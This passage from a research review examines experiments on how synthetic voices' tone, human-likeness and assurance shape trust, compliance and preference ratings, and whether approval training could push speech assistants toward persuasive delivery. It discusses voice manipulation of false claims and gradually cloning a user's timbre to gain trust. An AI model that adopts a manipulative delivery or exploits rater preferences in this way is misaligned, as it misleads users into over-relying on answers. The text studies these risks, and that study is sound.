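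Listeners' beliefs about a speaker can matter more than the speaker's tone. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu (2025) first had 38 people identify the emotion in Mandarin sentences. They got 80% right for human actors and 73% for a synthetic voice, with the largest gaps for sadness and fear. In a second experiment, 53 people heard happy, sad, angry and neutral clips in everyday situations, such as a colleague giving feedback on a project. Fan and Liu told about half of them that the speaker was human and the rest that it was an AI, although both groups heard a mixture of human and synthetic voices.

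Participants who believed the speaker was human gave trust ratings about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also said they would be more willing to follow advice or donate money. Tone had a smaller effect; participants trusted happy and neutral speech somewhat more than angry speech.

Many listening experiments are difficult to apply to voice assistants because the listeners were not told that the voices were synthetic. Bruder and colleagues did not mention AI until after the ratings, and asked people how much they would like to interact with "this person". Listeners later judged almost half of the synthetic clips to be human. Someone talking to ChatGPT Voice knows it is an AI and may discount its warmth for that reason, which those listeners had no reason to do.

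### Sounding more human is not always better

If people always preferred a more human voice, approval training would push voice assistants to sound more human. On average, listeners still rate human voices above synthetic ones. Bruder and colleagues found average attractiveness ratings of about 4.3 out of 7 for human voices and 3.5 for synthetic ones. Their synthetic voices date from December 2022, and newer ones may well have closed part of the gap.

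Listeners also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, different listeners' attractiveness ratings scored only 0.18. When the same people heard a clip again, their two ratings scored 0.71, so each person's taste was fairly stable but differed from other people's. A reward model that pools their ratings will learn an average that few of them share.

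In *Talking body*, 32 of the 195 people who heard the edited voice made unfavourable comments, such as that it was weird or unpleasant. Poor sound quality is a simpler explanation for this than the "uncanny valley", the common worry that something almost human is more disturbing than something obviously artificial. The edited voice was not almost human, since 216 other people who rated short clips of the four voices judged it the least lifelike, below even the basic synthetic voice. Some people also said that it was unclear.

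Very smooth speech can also sound artificial. In Fan and Liu's first experiment, clips with more tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness sounded more natural, with correlations of about 0.75. Training on naturalness ratings could therefore teach an assistant to add these irregularities. There is little evidence so far that this alone would make people trust it more, since the more human voices in *Talking body* were not clearly trusted more.

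### From ratings to behaviour

Ratings are close to direct evidence for the preference claim, since many approval signals are ratings too, but they are much weaker evidence for the reliance claim. The researchers who compared cloned and human voices acknowledge that ratings may not predict what people do. The experiment by Cohn and colleagues shows how ratings and behavior might differ, because participants rated spoken answers as more accurate but were no less likely to say that they would check them. Even that was only a stated intention, and participants didn't have to follow through on it.

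The effect of a change in ratings also depends on how sure people need to be before they act, so the same change could produce a lot of over-reliance or none. Suppose a voice raises a listener's opinion of a wrong answer from "somewhat accurate" to "mostly accurate". She will now follow it if she acts on anything she considers mostly accurate, but not if she acts only on answers that seem completely accurate.

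None of these experiments compared ratings of right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether a voice helps or hinders listeners in telling the two apart.

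## Experiments on whether a voice changes decisions

Researchers can test the reliance claim directly only by giving people a decision and recording what they do after hearing a voice. They have done this with decisions about meals, medical symptoms, privacy requests, icy roads and board games. Most of these experiments measure compliance, or how often people do what the voice suggests. Compliance is over-reliance only when the suggestion is wrong, and many of the experiments had no right or wrong choice.

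### Options read in different voices

*Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) compared an older kind of synthetic voice, which joins snippets of recorded speech, with two newer voices generated by neural networks. Fifty listeners found the neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting meals. Another 101 people then heard four pairs of meal descriptions and picked the more appealing meal in each pair. For 73 of them, the older voice read one option and a neural voice read the other. The other 28 heard the older voice read both.

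People tended to pick the meal that the neural voice described. The effect size was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), which the researchers call small to medium. Participants also rated seven possible influences on their choices, and the way the assistant presented the meals had the lowest average rank. People who gave the presentation more weight were not significantly more likely to choose the neural voice's meals.

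The reported p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the voice made no difference, is 0.033, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test used 146 observations from 73 people, apparently because it counted each person's choices for the neural voices and their choices against those voices separately. The two counts always add up to four, so the second adds no information. Counting each person once would give a p-value of about 0.07.

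The older voice was also much slower, at about 100 words a minute compared with 150 and 180 for the neural voices, and its pitch varied less. Some people may have chosen a meal because they had taken in more of the description. Since an assistant normally reads every option in the same voice, the effect might not appear in ordinary use. It would matter more if an advertiser could pay for a better voice than its competitors had.

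Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, found much larger effects with material that included false statements. Their 36 Chinese participants had an average age of about 23. In one task, participants listened to several pieces of information and chose one. The researchers wanted them to choose a particular false one, which a synthetic female voice read either neutrally or in a style meant to sound authoritative, emotional or friendly. The table shows how often participants chose it.

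| Style | Neutral reading | Styled reading |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |

This is weaker evidence for the reliance claim than it first appears. The sample may be very small, since 5 and 17 people out of 22 would give the reported 22.7% and 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted some of the wording to suit the voice, so the wording may have contributed to the result. They checked that the question-answering material was inaccurate, but they don't make clear whether the other options were true. If those were also false, the voice affected only which false option people chose.

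In another task, participants heard a single false claim and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. An emotional voice raised trust slightly, from 4.97 to 5.20, but a friendly one lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42 and an urgent one from 4.78 to 3.85. A friendly voice made people more likely to choose a false statement from a list but lowered their trust in one they heard by itself. One explanation is that a distinctive voice draws attention to one option among several. Asking an assistant a question and getting one answer is more like the rating task.

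### One word spoken faster

*Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked for an effect using only one voice. In the study, 594 people in Britain listened to a permission request from an imaginary fitness app. The mildest version asked for the user's fitness goals and gender and promised to delete them after the session. The most intrusive one asked for medical history, which the company would share worldwide and keep for ten years. Each request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and participants clicked one of the two.

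The voice said "Decline" 20% faster than normal for some participants and "Accept" 20% faster for others. The researchers expected the slower word to stand out and get more clicks, so a fast "Decline" should have raised acceptance and a fast "Accept" should have lowered it.

| Request | Normal speed | Fast "Decline" | Fast "Accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Medium | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
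| Intrusive | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The prediction failed. The largest change was opposite to the predicted direction, as a fast "Accept" raised acceptance of the medium request by 16 percentage points, and none of the three rows shows a statistically significant difference. The researchers then noticed that both changes seemed to raise acceptance, so they combined the two groups and compared them with the normal-speed group. The odds of accepting were about 1.5 times as high in the combined group, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers advise caution, and because they decided to combine the groups after seeing the results, this finding is best treated as an idea for another experiment.

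The voice always said "Decline" first, so the order of the words may also have affected people's choices. Nobody gave away any real data, and accepting wasn't a mistake for someone who didn't mind sharing. People were no less satisfied with their choice when the researchers had changed the speed of a word.

An earlier part of the same project suggests that speech can also make people more cautious. Leschanowsky and colleagues showed or played permission requests to 343 people and asked how likely they were to accept, on a scale from 0 to 100. People were less willing to accept medium requests in speech than in writing. For mild and intrusive requests, the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

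### Self-diagnosis with a humanlike or machine-like voice

Unlike participants in these experiments, those in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) had opinions of their own that the voice could overturn. The 81 participants were recruited mostly through the researchers' own networks, although 16 took part at a live event in return for a slice of pizza. Each participant read eight short descriptions of patients, for a total of 648 trials. In each trial, they picked the most likely of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to a spoken recommendation from an AI, and then chose and rated again.

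The researchers scripted the recommendations so that the AI agreed with each participant's first choice for four patients and contradicted it for the other four. Participants heard one voice for the first four patients and another for the last four. The humanlike voice was expressive and included audible breaths and the German filler "ähm". The machine-like voice was flat, low and slightly slow. Apart from the fillers, the words were the same, and the researchers equalised the loudness.

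Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by 0.09 after contradiction. The table compares the two kinds of recommendation on each outcome and shows how much the difference between them varied by voice. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

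| Outcome | Contradiction compared with agreement | Size of that contrast with the humanlike voice, compared with the machine-like one |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the diagnosis | Odds 230 times as high (61 to 865) | 3.66 times as large (0.34 to 38.99) |
| Gain in confidence | 1.01 points lower (0.87 to 1.15) | 0.05 points smaller (0.33 smaller to 0.24 larger) |
| Time taken to decide | 1.82 times as long (1.64 to 2.02) | 0.92 times as large (0.75 to 1.13) |

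None of the differences between the voices is statistically significant. The result for confidence is still fairly informative, because the interval rules out a difference of more than about a third of a point. We learn very little about the diagnosis itself, because that interval runs from an effect about a third as large with the humanlike voice to one 39 times as large. The interval is this wide because participants changed their diagnosis in only four of the 324 trials in which the AI agreed with them, and an odds ratio becomes very unstable when one of the counts used to calculate it is close to zero.

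It is more useful to compare how often each voice changed people's minds when it contradicted them. The coefficients Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report imply that a typical participant would switch about 45% of the time with the humanlike voice and 42% with the machine-like one. Each voice contradicted participants 162 times, which gives a rough margin of error of 11 percentage points on the difference. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a humanlike voice changing one extra decision in ten, which would be a large effect for a product with millions of users.

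At the end, participants rated the humanlike voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy than the other, but not more competent. They rated both as fairly artificial, though, and the researchers acknowledge that a real human voice might have had more influence. The fillers may also have made the humanlike voice sound less confident, which could have cancelled out some of the benefit of its warmth.

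The researchers also did not score the diagnoses for correctness. They wrote the descriptions from a dataset of diseases and symptoms, but they were not medical professionals and no clinician checked the cases. A participant who switched may have moved to the right diagnosis, away from it, or between two wrong ones. The experiment therefore measured compliance, not over-reliance. The trial-level data are public, so someone could score each answer against the disease its description was based on. Those scores would be only a rough guide, because the disease dataset was artificially generated.

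Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the uneven changes in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. But a person without this bias could respond in much the same way. Suppose she gives her first diagnosis a 50% chance of being right and two alternatives 25% each. She thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and that its two possible mistakes are equally likely. If it agrees with her, the probability of her first diagnosis rises to 75%. If it recommends an alternative, the probability of that alternative rises to 50% and that of her first diagnosis falls to 33%. She should then switch to the alternative, with the same 50% confidence she had in her first diagnosis. Her confidence in her chosen diagnosis therefore rises when the AI agrees and stays the same when it disagrees, even though she treats its advice the same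 way in both cases.

### Advice from agents that make mistakes

A few experiments have used an agent that was unreliable or unhelpful. *Influence of Robots’ Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* describes one built around the game Battleship, in which players guess where their opponent's ships are. In a pre-study, 60 people helped the researchers choose one natural and one mechanical voice. In the main study, 68 people played with a robot as their assistant. The researchers recorded whether players accepted the robot's advice and how quickly they responded. They were concerned that people might over-rely on a robot with a natural voice even after seeing evidence that it was unreliable.

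Players expected robots to sound human, and they perceived the robot with the natural voice as safer. If a voice also makes players accept more advice, whether that is a problem depends on which advice they accept. A player who follows six more tips is probably better off if five of them are good, but has started to over-rely on the robot if five are bad.

*Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023) varied both how helpful an agent was and how it sounded while teams worked on a puzzle. Helpfulness affected teams' performance three-quarters of the way through, but not at the end. The voice made no significant difference to performance at either point, and it did not affect how trustworthy or intelligent the agent seemed. The researchers suggest that teams had enough time to discover when an agent was unhelpful and then ignored its bad advice.

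This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test of whether people can tell good advice from bad, because a team that has decided an agent is unhelpful can ignore everything it suggests. A voice assistant that is right nine times out of ten is harder to deal with, because the user has to spot the one wrong answer. Teams also got feedback from the puzzle, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a medicine or a tax rule may never find out that the answer was wrong.

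No published experiment appears to have varied only the voice of a voice assistant that gives both right and wrong answers and measured how often people followed each kind. Zhang and colleagues used false statements but did not compare them with true ones read in the same styles. The puzzle experiment varied helpfulness and voice together but measured the team's progress, which depends on much more than whether people followed a given piece of advice. The central question about reliance is therefore still open, though the experiment would not be difficult to run.

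### Sales and voices like one's own

The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) summarises marketing research led by Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and loudness. Her team used machine learning to measure how similar speakers' voices were to their listeners' voices. In more than 7,000 pitches to investors on the television programme *Shark Tank*, speakers were more persuasive when their voices were similar to their listeners'. The team also studied over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Among campaigns with audio, those whose speakers sounded more like the average member of their target audience raised hundreds of dollars more per contributor.

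These are real decisions about money, but the speakers were human and nobody assigned their voices at random. An entrepreneur who sounds like an investor may also come from the same region or be of a similar age, and either could help. Hyun's team therefore ran four experiments in which people listened to advertisements, and listeners again put more trust in speakers whose voices were similar or familiar. The university's summary doesn't include effect sizes.

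The finding could matter for voice assistants because cloning software can now copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. An assistant often hears its user speak, so a company could gradually make the assistant's timbre more like the user's. If users rated the more similar voice higher, training on those ratings might encourage the shift without anyone planning it. However, participants in Hyun's research did not have to tell good advice from bad, and a persuasive pitch may well have been for a good product.

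In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine using a voice assistant with a synthetic voice to check product reviews while shopping. Participants were more inclined to follow the assistant's suggestions when its tone was positive or neutral. Middle-aged male voices and younger female voices were the most persuasive, so the effect of age depended on the voice's gender.

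Cheerful voices read only favourable reviews, and sad or frustrated voices read only unfavourable ones, so comparing them directly would mix up the effect of tone with the effect of the review's content. It is fairer to compare an emotional and a neutral reading of the same kind of review. Participants also only reported in a survey what they would do, and didn't spend any money.

### Speaking uncertainty aloud

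If an assured voice can mislead people, hearing doubt in a voice might help them. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this with 218 Americans, who decided whether to salt the roads on twelve winter nights. Each participant started with an imaginary budget of $12,000. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a night that fell below freezing cost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Participants earned a small bonus for any money they had left.

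One group saw each forecast as a graph of possible temperatures. Another saw the graph without its temperature scale and read a paragraph that gave the most likely temperature and the range. Six more groups saw the same incomplete graph but heard the paragraph, each in a different synthetic voice. The paragraph included phrases such as "could potentially" and "more likely".

People who heard the forecasts made fewer rational decisions than those who read them or saw the full graph. They were more likely to leave the roads unsalted when the risk was high and to salt them when it was low. Yet they were more confident in their decisions than the readers were, averaging 85.5% compared with 82.4%. Listeners and readers got the same words, so these small differences seem to come from hearing the forecasts.

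The most likely reason listeners made worse decisions is that they had to rely on memory. The spoken forecasts lasted about 30 seconds and contained several numbers, and participants usually played them only once, whereas readers could look back at the paragraph. The evidence for worse decisions may be weaker than the reported p-value of 0.003 suggests, because a simple chi-square test treats each person's twelve decisions as independent, and they probably resembled one another.

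The differences between the six voices were smaller. The quality of people's decisions did not vary significantly between them, although the p-value of 0.069 was close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Three voices were male and three female, and the voice's gender made no detectable difference. Confidence was slightly higher with voices that were high-pitched for their gender, by about two points for each standard deviation of pitch. None of the measured voice features affected trust ratings.

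Stokes and colleagues tried to make the voices sound uncertain by slowing the uncertain phrases to 65% of normal speed and lowering their pitch by 5%. But they did this for all six voices, so no group heard the same forecast without these changes. The experiment therefore can't show whether the changes helped, made things worse or went unnoticed.

Hesitant phrasing would also have been a poor way to improve decisions, because every forecast contained the same hesitant phrases, so they didn't show which forecasts were less certain. Zhang and colleagues tested a deliberately uncertain voice, which had little effect on trust in the question-answering task, where average ratings went from 4.52 to 4.67 out of 7. They didn't match the voice's hesitation to the accuracy of the information either.

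### Why impressions move more reliably than behaviour

In the self-diagnosis experiment, the humanlike voice clearly changed what people thought of the speaker but did not detectably change what they decided. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite Seaborn and colleagues' 2021 survey of earlier research, which found that people generally rated humanlike voices as more likable, and often as more trustworthy, but found inconsistent evidence that those voices were more persuasive.

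Experiments find effects on impressions more often than on decisions partly because decisions are a less sensitive measure. A choice between two options shows only whether a person changed her mind, so it misses small changes of opinion that a rating can register. An experiment needs about 1,560 independent decisions for each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 45% to 50%. It needs only about 63 people for each voice to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in ratings. Most of the experiments described here were large enough to find differences in impressions but too small to find modest differences in behaviour, so their null results are weak evidence that voices don't affect behaviour.

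A voice may also influence a decision less than a rating of warmth, because people making a decision have more information to consider. Someone choosing a diagnosis can weigh the symptoms, her own first guess and the AI's reasons as well as the voice. In the self-diagnosis experiment, the recommendation included two or three sentences connecting the diagnosis with the symptoms, and these were the same in both voices.

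Experience with a partner can further reduce the influence of its voice. Stokes and colleagues describe an economic game by Knight and colleagues in which the voice did not significantly affect how much people invested, because players responded to how their partner behaved. The teams in the puzzle experiment seem to have done the same. But Pias and colleagues describe another investment game, by Torre and colleagues, in which people trusted a voice agent more when they could hear a smile in its voice.

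Ratings don't always exaggerate the effect of a voice. In an experiment by Marta Romeo and colleagues, people helped a robot through a maze, and the robot made mistakes at planned points. People's behavior in the game suggested that they trusted the robot more when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had its default robotic one, but in questionnaires they reported trusting it more with the robotic voice. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports a different mismatch, in which people may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic, though "sounds" may refer to its wording as much as its voice.

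These mismatches are a problem for developers who use surveys to check whether a new voice is safe. Users who say they trust the new voice no more than the old one may still follow its advice more often, and users who say they like it better may follow its advice no more often, or even less.

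## Which voices and replies people choose in side-by-side tests

Preference training often starts from choices between two replies, so researchers can test the preference claim fairly directly by playing people two versions and asking which they like better. In several large comparisons of this kind, people generally chose voices that were lively, fluent and suited to the words, which were not always the voices that sounded most human.

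### Sounding human and being good to talk to

In a November 2026 study of customer-service calls, Girard and colleagues tested separately which voices sound human and which ones people prefer. They took 120 short turns that actors had improvised as customer-service staff, and had six commercial TTS systems speak the same words, using eight voices from each. In every trial, a listener heard what the customer had just said, then two agents giving the same reply. Half the listeners chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would prefer to talk to. Both groups heard the same trials, and nobody told them which agents were human. Every clip also went through a simulated phone line, which reduced differences in sound quality but kept the timing and most of the pitch pattern.

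In one part of the study, 199 listeners compared the actors' recordings with the synthetic versions. They chose the synthetic voice in 19% of judgements about which agent sounded human, but in 36% of judgements about which they would rather talk to. On the first question, listeners clearly chose the actors over every system, but on the second they chose Cartesia's voices 49% of the time, effectively a tie.

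Some of this difference could be noise. People who find a question hard will answer it less consistently, which would pull 19% towards 50% even if they didn't like synthetic voices. But noise alone would leave the systems in the same order on both questions, and the order changed when another 455 listeners compared the systems with each other. The table gives the chance that each of four systems would beat an average one.

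| System | Sounds more like a real person | Preferred to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

All of these changes except ElevenLabs' are statistically significant. The two judgements are still related. Cartesia came first on preference and nearly tied for first on human-likeness, and OpenAI's system came last on both.

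The gap matters because a developer has to choose which question to ask. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the actors' lead corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.45 on the first question and 0.58 on the second. If a model initially used actor-like and synthetic-sounding delivery equally often, training at β = 0.5 would raise the actor-like share to about 95% with the first question and 76% with the second. So approval favours a human sound, but much less than a naturalness test would suggest, and would hardly do so at all if the alternative were Cartesia's voices.

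Girard and colleagues also measured seven features of prosody. Listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, both when picking the voice they preferred and when picking the one that sounded more human. Pitch variation mattered more for preference, with a standard increase multiplying the odds of being preferred by 1.25 times as much as the odds of sounding human. Preferred voices also tended to fall more in pitch on the last word. A falling pitch can make a voice sound certain and a fast pace can make it sound competent, so listeners may have been choosing an assured delivery, although nobody asked them about assurance.

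That would fit the argument about approval training well, but the evidence is only correlational because the researchers didn't change one feature at a time. Listeners may have preferred a brisk agent just because it is less tiresome on the phone. Both agents also said the same words, so listeners never had to weigh an attractive delivery against a wrong answer.

The study also tested three automatic naturalness scores, which come from models trained to predict listeners' ratings. All three ranked the actors below every TTS system. For two of them, listeners were less likely to think the higher-scoring clip was human. A developer who used one of these scores as a reward could make a voice sound less human while believing it sounded more human.

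### Expression, clarity and well-placed hesitations

The largest comparison comes from India, where many people prefer to use digital services by voice. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems from 1,915 native speakers across ten languages. Raters saw a sentence, heard two systems read it and gave an overall verdict. They then compared the two clips on six qualities, but could not change their overall verdict.

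The researchers trained a classifier to predict the overall verdict from the six judgements. It was right 86% of the time in five languages it had not been trained on, so raters seem to weigh these qualities similarly across languages. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions. Expressiveness meant how well the intonation and emotion suited the sentence, not just how strong they were. Liveliness came next, along with voice quality, which covered how natural and human the voice sounded. Background noise and skipped or invented words counted for less, probably because most systems rarely had these faults.

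The order of the questions is a weakness. Raters can't change their verdict to match their later answers, because it is locked, but they can still adjust those answers to justify it. Someone who has just chosen a voice may call it more expressive to be consistent. This would make all six qualities seem more important than they are, perhaps especially those that are hardest to define.

A commercial study in English had a similar result. Askable Labs (2026), a research firm, compared 17 TTS models with each other and with recordings from real interviews. Across 15,217 comparisons, how well the emotion and tone suited the words had 46% of the weight in predicting overall preference, while naturalness had 35% and accurate pronunciation 19%.

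Eight of the 17 models ranked above the human recordings, but the comparison put the humans at a disadvantage because many of their recordings were muffled or noisy. Human clips lost 138 of the 180 comparisons in which raters complained about their recording quality. The interviewees also often described emotional events in a matter-of-fact way. Girard and colleagues' comparison was fairer to the humans, since it used trained actors and put every voice through the same phone line.

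Raters' comments in the Askable study suggest that people want expression only up to a point. They complained about flat delivery 1,128 times and about excessive emotion 452 times. Raters repeatedly criticized one model, and sometimes praised it, for sounding breathy or "sexy". One rater preferred a synthetic clip to a human one even though it sounded like someone "trying to sell the listener on something". This single comment shows that a person can notice a persuasive delivery and still approve of it.

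Hesitations such as "um" also drew mixed reactions. Raters' comments on them were 55 favourable to 19 unfavourable for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, but 2 favourable to 82 unfavourable for Lightning V3.1. Comments on hesitations in the human recordings split almost evenly. Listeners therefore share the built-in preference for fillers in Lu and colleagues' reward model only when the hesitations are well executed.

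In these comparisons, every voice read the same words. When the words differ too, an attractive delivery might make up for a worse answer. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) suspect this happened when they compared ten speech models in *S2S-Arena*. Doubao, a Chinese model, sometimes beat OpenAI's GPT-4o-realtime despite its more limited knowledge, and they suggest its colloquial, expressive speech was part of the reason. Elsewhere, a model with a feeble voice lost to an otherwise weaker one that spoke more clearly, even though its feebleness arguably made the first model sound more human.

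However, these are the researchers' interpretations of selected cases. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the large-scale comparisons using three criteria, one of which was expressiveness. In an earlier check, the model had agreed with human judges 83% of the time. Ordinary users may also care less about a fitting tone than specialists do. In *ParaS2S* (2025), ten people outside the expert team often gave high scores to spoken replies whose tone was slightly wrong for the situation.

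### The same words in text and audio

Researchers know far more about preferences between written replies than between spoken ones, but the findings on written replies may not hold for voice assistants. The clearest evidence is a study by Broukhim and colleagues, in which people who heard the replies and people who read the same words agreed on the better reply for only 53 of 100 prompts.

Random variation between raters explains some of this disagreement, but probably not most of it. Each group's average scores were fairly reliable, and a rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that two groups with identical underlying preferences would agree on nearly 80 prompts. That may be too high, because the reliability figures also reflect differences between prompts, which don't affect which option in a pair wins. Listeners and readers agreed more often when both groups had a strong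 preference.

Broukhim and colleagues found no overall difference between listeners and readers, such as a greater liking for short or friendly replies, that a developer could allow for by adjusting text data. Hearing the replies strengthened the preference on some prompts and weakened or reversed it on others. The preferred reply changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of prompts that made sense on their own.

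In their written reasons, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", while readers more often wrote about "detail" and the "response". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that hearing a reply makes people ask whether it would help the user, while reading it encourages them to examine its content. If so, listeners might be less likely to spot a factual error, but the study didn't test this.

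Length bias, the tendency to favour longer replies regardless of content, was weaker in audio. A standard increase in length was associated with a rise of 4.9 points out of 100 among readers and 3.5 among listeners, though the evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.045). Listeners have to sit through a longer reply and can't see at a glance, as readers can, that it is longer and looks more thorough.

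Listeners also rated the sound of each clip separately from the quality of the answer. Higher sound ratings tended to go with higher answer ratings, by about 7.8 points for each standard deviation. The corresponding figure for length in the same analysis was only 3.3 points. Liking a voice may make its answer seem better, in which case a developer could raise content scores by improving the sound. The influence could also run the other way, with people who like an answer giving its sound a higher rating.

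Listeners usually chose a winner based on a smaller difference in scores than readers did, but a much livelier voice reduced this gap between listeners and readers by about three-fifths. That voice also came from a different text-to-speech system and spoke faster, so its liveliness may not be the reason.

These results are a problem for developers who build speech training data by converting written replies to audio with TTS and keeping readers' choices as labels. If the 53% figure holds more widely, almost half of those labels would go to the reply that listeners like less. However, the replies in this study were written to be read, and replies written for speech might produce a different pattern.

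### What users say about their choices

Users' explanations can show why they chose a reply, such as for its humanlike qualities or its accuracy. In *Mind the Gap!* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), 484 people spoke to pairs of AI systems and cast about 7,500 votes on the replies. The replies appeared as text, so the votes show what people want when they talk to an assistant, but not how they respond to its voice.

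Li and colleagues read 100 of the explanations that users had volunteered. The most common reasons were:

| Reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | 31% |
| Helpfulness | 24% |
| Replying in an appropriate language | 12% |
| Accuracy | 11% |
| Human-likeness | 11% |

Human-likeness counted both for and against a reply. One user liked a model for being friendly and inquisitive, while another liked one for admitting that it couldn't have opinions. Training on the combined votes might therefore do little to change how human-like replies are, even though individual users care about it a good deal.

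Users mentioned accuracy just as rarely, although about half of the requests in a separate sample were knowledge questions. They may have taken accuracy for granted when both answers looked plausible, or been unable to check. Their stated reasons also may not fully reflect what influenced their choices, as the meal experiment by Dubiel and colleagues suggested.

For *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected choices from people who heard the replies during their own conversations on a chat platform run by Scale AI. Sometimes two models answer the same question aloud, and the user picks one without knowing which models they are. The platform gives the user's regular model an unfamiliar voice for the comparison and matches the two voices by gender.

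After choosing, users can say that the losing model misheard them, gave an insufficient answer or sounded worse, but there is no option specifically for a false answer. Insufficient answers accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn but 43% from the eleventh turn onwards, so content seems to matter more as a conversation goes on. Users can vote after hearing three seconds of each reply, which is long enough to form an impression of a voice but rarely long enough to hear a full answer. They can also read a transcript, which may be one reason they preferred longer replies here too.

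These conversations give users few chances to reward accuracy. In a companion post with the same title, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) report that 81% of the prompts were conversational or open-ended. They also found that one model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst. Similarly, Girard and colleagues found that the voices within a TTS system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems themselves. A company can therefore gain a lot of approval by choosing a different voice from its catalogue, without any preference training.

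### Evidence from text against humanlike replies

The main counterevidence to the preference claim comes from written replies. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found that people tend to prefer the less humanlike of two replies. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" rather than "It said":

HumT = log [P("He/She said" + text) / P("It said" + text)]

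A score above zero means the text is more typical of a person than of a thing. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero and a piece of computer code scores below it. The measure uses only the first 300 characters of a reply and picks up features such as "I", other pronouns and warm language. Four student annotators labelled samples of text as humanlike or not, and their labels broadly matched the scores.

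Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five collections of written replies. The preferences came from people in four collections and from the AI model GPT-4 in the fifth. In every collection, the preferred replies had lower scores on average. The difference was largest in PRISM, the dataset Broukhim and colleagues used for their prompts, where preferred replies averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones about 0.08. Since the scores are logarithms, this makes the preferred replies about 4% less humanlike. The difference is small, but it was consistent even though many other qualities influence which reply wins.

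Greetings were a possible exception. The preferred replies to greetings were about 3% more humanlike, but this difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore better evidence that the general dislike of humanlike replies disappears for greetings than that it reverses.

The researchers also used direct preference optimization to train a model on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply was the less humanlike one. They drew the pairs from three of the collections, including the one that GPT-4 had labelled. The model's replies became less humanlike, but so did those of another model trained on 500 pairs chosen without regard to HumT. In the second case, ordinary preference data reduced the cue that approval training is said to amplify. When annotators compared the first model with the original, they preferred the new replies 40% of the time and the old ones 36%, a difference that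 was not significant. Those who liked the new replies found them more concise and were glad that the model no longer pretended to have feelings.

Other text data suggest the opposite, at least on warmth. Arena, which runs the comparison site Chatbot Arena, used an AI model to classify the tone of replies on the site. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though this may be partly because they were also better in other ways. The two results are also compatible, since a reply can be enthusiastic without saying "I" or claiming to have feelings.

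HumT also combines qualities that the argument about approval training needs to keep apart. The preferred replies sounded less warm but also higher in status, as if they came from someone with more authority. Earlier research treats "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" as more humanlike than "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe", so some of the apparent dislike of human-likeness could be a dislike of hedging. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) would fit with this, as it found that Chatbot Arena users tend to favour confident statements over admissions of uncertainty. People may therefore reward confident wording even though the HumT results count against the idea that they reward warmth.

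It is unclear how far these results apply to voice. Listeners can't skip phrases like "I'd be happy to help with that" as readers can, so people might dislike them even more in speech. On the other hand, people make more small talk with voice assistants, and they may want a more humanlike reply to chitchat than to a coding question. Chitchat made up 40% of the prompts in the Scale AI comparisons, even after the researchers filtered out simple greetings.

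HumT also can't measure delivery, because a sentence gets the same score whether the voice is flat or lively. People may well want plain words in an expressive voice. A speech-native model trained on their choices might then drop pleasantries while its voice became livelier, and someone who read only the transcripts would conclude that it had become less humanlike.

Researchers could test this by recording each answer with and without pleasantries, in both a flat voice and an expressive one. If listeners disliked the pleasantries in both voices, the HumT finding would extend to the wording of spoken replies. If they disliked them only in the flat voice, the problem would be the mismatch between friendly words and a flat tone. In that case, training on approval might well increase both the pleasantries and the expressiveness.

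## Training speech models on human ratings

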